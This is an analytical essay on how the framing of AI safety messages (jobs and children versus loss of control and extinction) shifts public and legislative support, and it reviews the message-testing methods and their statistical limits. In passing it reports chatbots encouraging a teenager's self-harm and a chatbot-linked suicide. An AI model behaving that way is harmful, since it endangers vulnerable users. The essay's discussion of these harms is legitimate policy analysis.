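# How the Framing of AI Safety Messages Changes Support Among Different Groups

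## What a message test measures

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out more than others. Social scientists have studied it for decades in debates over welfare, civil liberties and war. More recently, researchers, campaigners and pollsters have taken it up in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about which framings win support for safety rules, which are laws and standards meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

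The same policy can be presented in different ways, each of which is called a frame. For example, two messages might both argue that the government should require independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful new AI system. One might tell of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm, and argue that testing would catch such faults before they reach families. The other might warn that AI systems could become too capable for anyone to correct or shut down, and argue for finding this out before release. Readers of the first message will probably judge the rule as a form of child protection, and readers of the second as a guard against losing control of the technology, so their support for it may differ.

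### Changing the question or making an argument

Framing in this sense differs from the wording of a survey question. The political scientist James Druckman's *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of effect. An emphasis framing effect occurs when a speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others, as when people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether they hear about free speech or public safety. An equivalency framing effect occurs when people respond differently to logically equivalent versions of the same question. In the best-known case, which the paper recounts, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected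 result. When it was described as 400 people dying, 78% chose the gamble.

Survey wording can have a similar effect. In the mid-1970s, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman accepts such cases as framing effects only where the two wordings are equivalent, and equivalent wordings are hard to find for AI policy. For example, "delay release until a system passes safety tests" mentions delay and requires a pass, while "require safety tests before release" only requires testing. A gap between the answers could simply mean that people noticed the difference. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that publishes polls on AI, has also run wording comparisons. These comparisons help show how much a headline figure depends on its phrasing, but they don't measure how an argument affects someone who hears it.

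To measure a message's effect, researchers have to keep the question fixed while varying what comes before it, including earlier questions. In an experiment Druckman cites, 36% of Americans would let Communist reporters work in the United States, but 73% would when they were first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Similarly, if a poll lists five dangers of AI before asking about regulation, all respondents have in effect received a message before they answer.

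### The methods

The most direct test is a randomized experiment. A computer randomly assigns participants to read a message or to join a control group that does not, and everyone then answers the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the difference between their answers, called the message effect, estimates what the message did.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and the control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New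 York Times*. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. This is a change in beliefs about risk, and people can come to think AI is more dangerous without wanting any particular law.

Only a comparison with a control group can show that a message changed minds. Suppose half the participants read about the teenager, the other half read about loss of control, and support ends up four points higher in the first group. The story about the teenager may have raised support, or the warning about loss of control may have lowered it. Comparing both groups with a control group that read neither message would show which happened.

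The result of a message test also depends on what the control group sees. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, found that each of four messages increased people's intention to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. Without the second comparison, the researchers could have credited the four appeals with an effect that any reminder would have had. Similarly, an AI safety frame that increases support compared with no message may do no better than a plain description of the policy.

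Even a good experiment measures something narrower than political success. Participants read a message chosen by the researcher, usually without a reply from an opponent, and report their views minutes later. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 framing experiments on political subjects and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. The effects were small in more realistic studies where frames competed, and effects on behaviour were negligible.

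Pollsters often skip the control group and ask people whether some fact makes them more or less supportive. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, explain why the answers are unreliable. In 2017 a poll of 575 Alabama voters asked whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock argue that many respondents were using the question to say they supported Moore anyway, rather than to report a change. In their experiments, letting people state their level of support before asking how it had changed substantially reduced exaggerated reports of change. They got better estimates by asking people for their present view and then for the view they would have held without the information, though people sometimes guess wrongly about that too. So if 60% of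 respondents tell a pollster that a warning about AI makes them more likely to back a law, many of them may have backed it before the warning.

A forced choice makes people pick between two positions, for instance that the government should require safety tests even if this slows companies down, or that it should leave testing to companies so that the country stays ahead. This is a reasonable way to find out which side of a trade-off people favor, and it stops them from agreeing with everything. But the result depends on how well the pollster wrote the losing side, and it hides people who reject both positions or have no view. A forced choice measures where people stand, and it can show whether a message changes their answers only if the pollster also randomly varies what they read beforehand.

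MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) ranks messages against one another. Participants see a small set of messages, perhaps four, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with new sets until the analyst can compute a score for each message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) used a test of this type on AI messages with 1,063 respondents. The method is cheap and separates messages that respondents would all rate seven out of ten. But the scores are only relative, so one message will rank first even if none of them would persuade anyone.

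Researchers disagree about whether the message people find most compelling is also the one that persuades them most. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitudes, and concluded that such judgments are valuable for designing campaigns. But this correlation can arise even when ratings don't show which message is more persuasive, because people who already favour AI regulation tend to like any message in favour of it. If message A gets an average rating of 7 and 62% of its audience support regulation afterwards, while message B gets a 6 and 65% do, a campaign that goes by ratings will pick the weaker message. Ratings and attitudes may still correlate within each audience, because most of the high ratings may come from supporters.

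In pre-tests for the COVID-19 studies, participants rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message, but later randomized tests did not confirm this advantage. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* likewise cautions that people can think better of a message without changing their attitudes. Expert judgment does not solve this problem either. In a study described in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), campaign professionals were no better than members of the public at predicting the effectiveness of 172 messages on 21 issues.

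A conjoint experiment randomizes the policy instead of the argument for it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. For each option, such as safety first, the researchers computed a marginal mean, which is the average rate at which people chose proposals with that option, whatever else the proposals contained. The marginal mean was 12 percentage points higher for safety than for innovation. Since the average in a two-way choice is 50%, people chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%.

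Because the features vary at random, the design shows how each one affects a proposal's appeal, which a plain question about "AI regulation" cannot do. The 56% figure does not mean that 56% of people put safety first, since a minority with strong feelings can shift the average as much as a majority with mild ones. The choices also don't show whether people like either option. Lundgren and Tallberg used separate ratings for that, and even the less popular features scored above the midpoint. A conjoint experiment can suggest what to put in a bill, but it provides little evidence about how to argue for it, because participants haven't necessarily changed their minds about anything.

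In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a speech or watch an advertisement. The moderator sees their responses as a line on a graph, often with a separate line for each party or sex. The test's strength is its detail, since a drop at the word "extinction" shows the scriptwriter which sentence to look at. But the groups are small, everyone hears the same script, and a raised dial records approval at that moment, which may come from people who already agreed.

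### Support is not response

The easiest mistake to make with these results is probably to confuse how much a group supports a policy with how much a message changes that support. Suppose an experiment on mandatory safety tests produces the following figures.

| Group | Support without the message | Support with the message | Message effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
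| Younger people | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The message raises support by five points in both groups, so the difference in effects is zero, even though older people's baseline support is 25 points higher. A pollster who reported only the results for people who saw the message would find 75% support among older people and 50% among younger people, and might wrongly announce that the message "works best with older voters". If support in the younger group had instead risen from 45% to 55%, the message would have had twice as large an effect on them as on older people, though they would still support the policy less.

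A campaign can use baseline support to find its existing supporters. To choose a message for each group, it needs to know the difference in effects, which is much harder to measure.

### How large a test has to be

Suppose 1,000 people read a message, 1,000 do not, and support for the policy is around 60%. On a yes-or-no question the standard deviation σ, a measure of how much individual answers vary, is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. If N people divide equally between the two arms, the standard error of the message effect, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, is

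√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

With N = 2,000, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points. This is larger than the margin of about three points in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people because both arms contribute error. An observed effect of five points is compatible with a true effect from just under one point to just over nine.

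Now divide the same people into two equal groups, older and younger. The difference in effects is the message effect among the old minus the message effect among the young. It rests on four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The margin doubles to about 8.6 points. If one group makes up only a fifth of the sample, as people under 30 might, the margin is nearly 11.

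When a message has a statistically significant effect (larger than chance would usually produce) in one group but not in another, the result is often misread as evidence that the groups differ. Suppose the measured effect is seven points among women and five among men, with 1,000 of each in the experiment. The margin of error for each group is about six points, so only the effect among women is significant. But the gap between the two effects is two points, with a margin of error of 8.6 points, so there is no good reason to think that the message affects women and men differently.

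In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculated how many more people a study needs to estimate a difference in effects, which statisticians call an interaction, than to estimate an average effect. The estimated difference has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, the ratio of signal to noise falls to a quarter. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so restoring the ratio takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

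Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that the multiplier depends on how much the message's effect differs between groups. The totals below come from applying the formulas to a message with an average effect of five points and support near 60%. They assume groups of equal size and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the average effect takes about 3,000 people.

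| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Difference in effects | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 points | 3.75 points | 2.5 points | 48,000 |
| 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points | 12,000 |
| 10 points | 0 points | 10 points | 3,000 |

A test of ordinary size can detect a message that moves one group a lot and another hardly at all. It will mostly miss smaller differences between groups, which Gelman considers the sensible default assumption. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference between groups half that size. Only an exaggerated estimate of such a difference can reach statistical significance, so by Gelman's calculation the significant results overstate the true difference more than threefold. A real gap of 2.5 points between old and young, if detected, would be reported as a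 gap of eight or nine.

### Many comparisons and interested parties

The risk of a false positive grows with the number of comparisons a researcher makes. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A test of five messages on two sexes, four age bands and three party groups makes 45 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, about two of them would be expected to come out significant, and a press release could present those two as real findings.

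Statisticians handle this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons rises. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across their three experiments and reported each result with and without such a correction. In the third experiment, the existential headlines seemed to raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm on a ten-point scale, with a P value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if the headlines had no effect) of 0.04. After correction, the P value was 0.25, which is weak evidence of an effect.

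They had also preregistered all 69, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Preregistration stops researchers from finding a pattern and then claiming to have predicted it. It does not cover patterns outside the plan, and Gelman warns specifically against preregistering a main effect and then seeing what turns up in the subgroups. Repeating the experiment is another safeguard. In the COVID-19 studies, an appeal to reciprocity looked better than the standard message at first, but the researchers found no significant advantage when they ran nearly the same test about two weeks later. They said the earlier result might have been a false positive, or opinion might have hardened in the meantime.

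None of these margins accounts for who takes part. Most message tests recruit from opt-in panels, groups of people who sign up to answer surveys, usually for a reward. Hoes and Gilardi used the platform Prolific and balanced their samples by ideology and gender. Lundgren and Tallberg used the survey firm Dynata, with quotas for age, gender and education. Even with quotas, panel members may still differ from other people of the same age and education in, for example, how much they use AI. This is a more serious problem for baseline support than for message effects, because random assignment keeps the comparison fair among participants. But if people who enjoy surveys are easier to persuade, the message effect will not carry over to the public either.

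A message test's sponsor can also influence its results. An advocacy group has reason to test honestly, because it wants to know which message works, but it may publish selectively because it also wants people to believe its cause is popular. AI companies and their trade groups have the same mixed motives. The sponsor's influence may not show in the statistics, because it enters earlier, when someone writes a vivid version of the favoured argument and a dull version of its rival. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at advocacy and campaign organisations, at least state openly that their purpose is to mobilize the public.

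Readers can check for much of this if the sponsor releases every message it tested, the full questionnaire and the data, but not if it publishes only a single percentage in a press release. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* lists six corrections to a study of political campaigns' own experiments. It gives corrected figures recomputed from data in a public archive, so outsiders can confirm that none of the corrections changed a conclusion.

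## The case for leading with jobs and children

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, wants campaigners to start with harms people can easily picture, such as losing a job or seeing a child grow attached to a chatbot. Two of its staff make the case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, with co-authors from the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of human extinction seriously and want policies that reduce it, but they doubt that talking about it directly will get enough people to pressure politicians.

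Their argument starts from salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others. When few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials largely decide what happens, and in the United States the technology lobby is strong. Majorities tell pollsters they want strict rules for AI, but this gives politicians little reason to act if voters care more about other issues. So campaigners first have to make AI matter more to people, as films such as *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change.

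### AI among other worries

The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on this survey, report that participants ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about specific effects, 57% worried about what AI would do to jobs and 60% about what it would do to relationships. Among parents, 52% worried about their child befriending an AI, and 69% about their child having a romantic relationship with one. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average about AI's negative effects.

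Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several pressures making life less secure, rather than as a problem in itself. Other research fits this conclusion. In a focus group for *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion, a former teacher in Lancashire said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." In Sweden, Futurion (2026) found that people considered war, terrorism and crime the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make them worse. A campaigner could therefore connect AI to a worry people already have, instead of trying to create a new one.

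But these figures measure only how many people are worried, and they don't clearly favour jobs over loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same share as for jobs or relationships. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay that supports their conclusion, cites a much lower figure of 36% from the same foundation's research, down from 67% two years earlier. Differences in question wording could explain the gap. Even if the higher figure is right, Trippenbach and colleagues would say that worry about loss of control has not led people to act, and they use psychology to explain why.

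### The psychology

According to terror management theory, people reminded of death hold more tightly to their existing beliefs and dismiss whatever disturbed them. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then make most of them dismiss the subject.

However, their best example of an effective story is also about death. In August 2025, news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, led to a surge in searches for "AI suicide". If reminders of death drove people away, this story should have done so too. In Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction also did better than warnings about existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Even if reminders of death do make people cling to their existing beliefs, this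 could help the campaign among those who already distrust technology companies.

A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe the warning. One commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* said they would not join a movement focused only on extinction, because they thought the arguments for extinction risk were wrong, but would join one about harms that are already visible. A single comment is weak evidence, but Trippenbach and colleagues also cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. Campaigners might overcome disbelief with good evidence or a trusted expert, but if people are avoiding thoughts of death, a more convincing warning might only make them avoid the subject more.

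People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development feel unrealistic. A quantity that doubles every six months is about a thousand times larger after five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Someone who expects it to keep growing by the amount it gained in the first six months would predict that it would be only 11 times larger. This bias may well make the danger seem distant, but it is a weak reason to talk about jobs instead, since it would also make people underestimate how soon AI could do their work. Campaigners can also explain loss of control without asking anyone to project exponential growth.

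The self-reference effect gives more direct support. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and losing a job is easier to imagine than being outcompeted by a superintelligent machine. The classic experiments measured memory, however, so other evidence is needed to link the effect to political action. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) provides some evidence. Interventions that emphasized social relevance were the most effective at getting people to share articles and petitions, while those that made people think about the future were the most effective at motivating a wider range of actions, including donating and volunteering. Some interventions did both by asking people to imagine a future scenario involving themselves or people close to them. So a message about the future can still feel personal, and a campaigner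 could describe how a future loss of control would affect one family.

Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though few viewers had experienced anything like it. They reply that the Second World War was still within living memory and that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the obstacle is unfamiliarity, which can change. A serious accident with an AI system might give people the reference point they now lack.

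Finally, people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A news story about a named child gives them one. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero for years, even after the Center for AI Safety's widely reported 2023 statement on extinction, and rose only when the suicide stories appeared. Still, searches measure curiosity rather than support, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search interest is volatile and doesn't necessarily predict lasting engagement. They also acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that avoidance of death or self-reference works this way for AI.

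### The October 2025 message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which themes would move people to act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States took the MaxDiff test. In each of 15 questions, they picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

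The number of times each message appeared is roughly

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,540

or a little over three times per participant. This is less evidence than it may seem, because someone who dislikes a message the first time will probably dislike it the third time too. The test is closer to having 1,063 opinions of each message than 3,540.

A score of zero means that participants picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst. Participants pick one best and one worst message in each question, so the scores balance out around zero, and some themes have to score below zero even if all of them are persuasive.

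| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children |
| Children | Second | People aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | Trump voters; the oldest participants |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
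| Existential risk | Last | People aged 18 to 24, for whom it came fourth of six |

The results by group don't fit the idea that people respond most to messages directly about their own lives. People over 65 were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, though most of them have retired. The theme of children ranked second among people without children. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that grandparents are worried about AI's effects on society. If so, a warning about young people's jobs might work best when people hear it from their own children or grandchildren.

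The appeal of inequality to people aged 25 to 34 seems to mean that the theme did better with them than with other age groups, not that they preferred it to jobs, since Trippenbach and colleagues also report that jobs and children beat the more abstract themes in every group. The same distinction applies to the appeal of weapons to Trump voters. Trippenbach and colleagues overstate one group result when their summary describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", because it came fourth among the youngest adults. If that group made up an eighth of the sample, it had only about 130 people, and even a simple percentage from so few people has a margin of error of more than eight points. The comparison of groups also relies on ranks, which don't show whether two themes were far apart or nearly tied.

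Another limit is that each theme's score depended on just three messages. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, in which someone's AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero. Scores varied least among the children messages, so that theme's high score is less likely to be an accident of wording. But other writers might have written better warnings about extinction or worse ones about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages.

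### What people prefer and what moves them

Everyone in the test saw a mixture of messages, and there was no control group. On average, about eight of the 15 questions each person answered included a message about existential risk, usually next to messages about other dangers. The ranking therefore shows which messages Americans preferred when comparing them, but it doesn't show which would increase support for safety rules.

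This matters less here than it would for a campaign trying to win over opponents, because the authors want to mobilize people who are already uneasy about AI, who may be more likely to read and share a message they like. But the authors in effect asked participants to predict what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, and people can be wrong about that.

A climate experiment suggests that people can be wrong about which messages will motivate them. *Tell don’t ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomized trial of social media messages, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told people what to do worked better in the trial, as Shreedhar explains in LSE's *How climate movements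 can use social media* (2026). Pictures of floods close to home also did well. The trial therefore casts doubt on the Seismic Foundation's method but gives some support to its conclusion, since a flooded street is the kind of concrete harm the foundation recommends emphasizing.

Preferences and effects may also differ for stories about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements of risk about jobs and children did better than emotional storytelling. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* instead measured 1,794 people's concern about AI before and after they read a story. Every story increased concern, and stories about an identifiable victim increased it significantly more than statistical ones. A personal story might therefore rank below a plain statement in a comparison of short messages and still be the better way to raise concern. Messages about existential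 risk can also have an effect despite their low ranking, since Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised people's estimates of the danger.

### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned to measure action more directly. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, its director described experiments with eight conditions, covering harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The outcomes would include both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

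The British trial surveyed 3,467 adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes it as randomized and preregistered. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index of how well each harm mobilized people, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38, while human extinction scored lowest at 14.

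The best theme scored exactly 100, so the index probably expresses each result relative to that theme, and extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act on it. The essay's author does not explain what zero represents. If it represents people who read about no harm at all, extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental damage. The increases could be one percentage point for extinction and seven for environmental damage, or three and 21, and the difference would matter a great deal to a campaigner. Chance could also account for some of the gaps between themes. If the trial kept the eight planned conditions and divided people equally, each had about 430 participants, and a difference of less than about six points in petition signing between two conditions could easily be due to luck.

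The trial is better evidence than the MaxDiff ranking that extinction is a weak opening for a campaign, because it recorded a real action. It supports the case for jobs and children less strongly. The environment, which came first, was not among the Seismic Foundation's six themes, and the trial did not test harm to children separately. Jobs beat extinction in both studies, but in Britain they scored only a little over half as much as the environment. The essay's author expects stories about children and AI companions to do better than harm to relationships in general, which is plausible but untested. The author also gives results only for the whole sample, so they don't show whether responses differed by gender or age.

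Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. It may not have caused the action, since people already inclined to sign a petition may also have been angrier. By contrast, *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* reports an experiment with 31,324 American adults in which anger, guilt, sadness, anxiety and hope all predicted engagement. The interventions that most increased climate advocacy stirred both negative and positive emotions.

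The results may also depend on the news. During a scandal over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok, which coincided with the trial, the researchers noticed more anger about child safety in participants' written answers. Americans took the MaxDiff test in October 2025, when living costs were rising, which Trippenbach and colleagues think increased the appeal of messages about jobs. A campaign that chose its theme from either study would need to retest it before relying on it a year later.

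### From worry to political action

The strongest evidence against leading with jobs comes from the Seismic Foundation's own research. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Trippenbach and colleagues still recommend jobs as a leading theme and don't answer this finding directly. They generally advise campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs systematic regulation.

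This advice is easier to apply to worries about children than to worries about jobs. A parent who fears that a chatbot could encourage self-harm has an obvious reason to want companies to test chatbots before release. But an AI system could pass every safety test and still do an accountant's work, so people worried about their jobs might instead ask for retraining, unemployment benefits or taxes on automation. These may be good policies, but they would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

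Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest whom to approach first. In the five-country survey, participants placed themselves between pairs of opposing statements on 15 questions. The researchers combined questions that people tended to answer in similar ways, and a statistical model sorted participants into 20 groups with similar attitudes. Climate campaigners use a similar approach. According to *Messages, frames and messengers*, the British charity Climate Outreach divides the public by underlying values.

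From the 20 groups, the researchers picked five whose members worried more about AI or thought their jobs were exposed to it, and were more likely to take civic action. They concentrated on two of the five. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are keen users of AI who often have mid-level office or technical jobs. They are twice as likely as average to think that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. The "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are older, more affluent and socially progressive. They feel safer in their jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

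Trippenbach and colleagues call these two groups "particularly receptive" to messages about everyday harms. Their data don't show this, because they selected the groups based on what members already thought and did. They tested the messages four months later, on different people in only one of the five countries, and don't report the results for these groups. A campaign looking for volunteers could reasonably start with the World Guardians. But this group's support was already high, so a message may have little room to increase it, and someone who has never thought about AI regulation could respond more.

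The last step of the argument is that action on everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. After a chatbot-related suicide, for example, legislators might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these could later help with more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits or parental controls. Critics object that such a campaign conceals its real aim.

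The evidence so far is mixed. A 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by a Social Change Lab author described protests against particular AI harms as scattered and local. Activists rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, but such protests had not grown into a movement about the larger risks. By contrast, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of concern about children and which ministers have since extended. California legislators addressed children's chatbots and catastrophic risk in separate laws, so the rules on catastrophic risk there did not have to wait for the chatbot law to expand. In the same 2025 session, they passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced systems to publish how they manage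 catastrophic risks.

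## The case for speaking plainly about loss of control and extinction

Some campaigners think leading with jobs and children is a mistake, because laws about everyday harms would not prevent what they fear most, a loss of control over AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects human extinction to follow if companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It therefore wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute, proposes an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people access to current, safe applications.

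In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argues that policymakers will pass and enforce something as drastic as a halt only once they understand that everyone, including their own children, would otherwise die. On this view, a milder message would win a weaker rule at best, and policymakers would probably weaken it further because they normally compromise.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gives four reasons to speak directly about it. First, people notice when speakers hide what they think, and then trust them less. Second, hiding it is probably unnecessary, since politicians are more receptive than campaigners expect. At one dinner where others raised AI-assisted terrorism, an elected official replied that he was more worried about a superintelligence that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. Third, rules against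 deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to stop companies from building superintelligence. Fourth, there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to this one.

The strength of this argument depends on the rule a campaign wants. Worries about chatbots can win support for safety tests, so a campaign for tests could succeed without mentioning extinction. Those worries can hardly win support for a worldwide halt, so a campaign for a halt probably does have to explain the danger of extinction. Much of the disagreement about messages is therefore a disagreement about which rules are strict enough.

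SB 1047, a California bill, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares recalls advising the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. One drafter thought the veto proved this advice wrong, since an even milder bill might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz were warning that regulation would put the United States behind China, which suggested to Soares that they saw AI as an ordinary industry. A bill that required only annual reports gave them little reason to think otherwise. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

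People who take the danger seriously may still hesitate to support a halt. An interviewer asked J.D. Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Soares was nonetheless encouraged that Vance engaged with the question.

To test whether milder messages win support only for milder rules, researchers could randomly vary both the message and the rule. Participants would read about either extinction or a present harm, and then rate their support for either annual reports or an international halt. If MIRI is right, the extinction message should have a bigger advantage for the halt than for the reports. The evidence that MIRI and its allies cite doesn't come from experiments like this, and most of it concerns whether people will listen at all.

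### The lawmakers who signed

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, asks British lawmakers to support a statement that begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. García Martínez, who gave the briefings, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the MPs and staff who first saw the statement predicted nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians from across the political spectrum had signed it. García Martínez advises against changing the message to suit a party, and found that lawmakers' backgrounds influenced the meetings more than their party did.

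*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay by the originator of ControlAI's campaign plan, reports 112 supporters from more than 150 briefings. It concludes that persuading politicians is easier than getting their attention, telling them about the danger, or finding something for them to do about it.

The signatures show that using the word "extinction" doesn't rule out winning support, at least in a private meeting with someone who can answer questions. Even *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that the approach worked on parliamentarians. But the lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be more interested than their colleagues, and nobody randomly assigned some of them to hear a milder message. The statement also pairs its grave warning with a fairly modest request, asking only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Some supporters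 have since called in debates for a prohibition, but signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to one.

Politicians may also risk little by signing. A commenter on the essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter then searched for statements about AI by five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament among the campaign's results. Debates and hearings are better evidence of influence than signatures, though they are still far from legislation.

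ControlAI's past also gives some support to Soares's point about honesty. The group campaigned on deepfakes before it turned to superintelligence, and another commenter suspects it exaggerated that problem to slow AI down. The essay's author denies that the campaign was misleading, though. The commenter also knows the AI safety community well, and an ordinary voter might never have questioned the group's motive.

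Lawmakers may not separate existential risks from present-day harms as sharply as campaigners do. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a US House subcommittee discussion that turned to existential fears. Members also raised AI-generated pornography and federal workers' use of chatbots.

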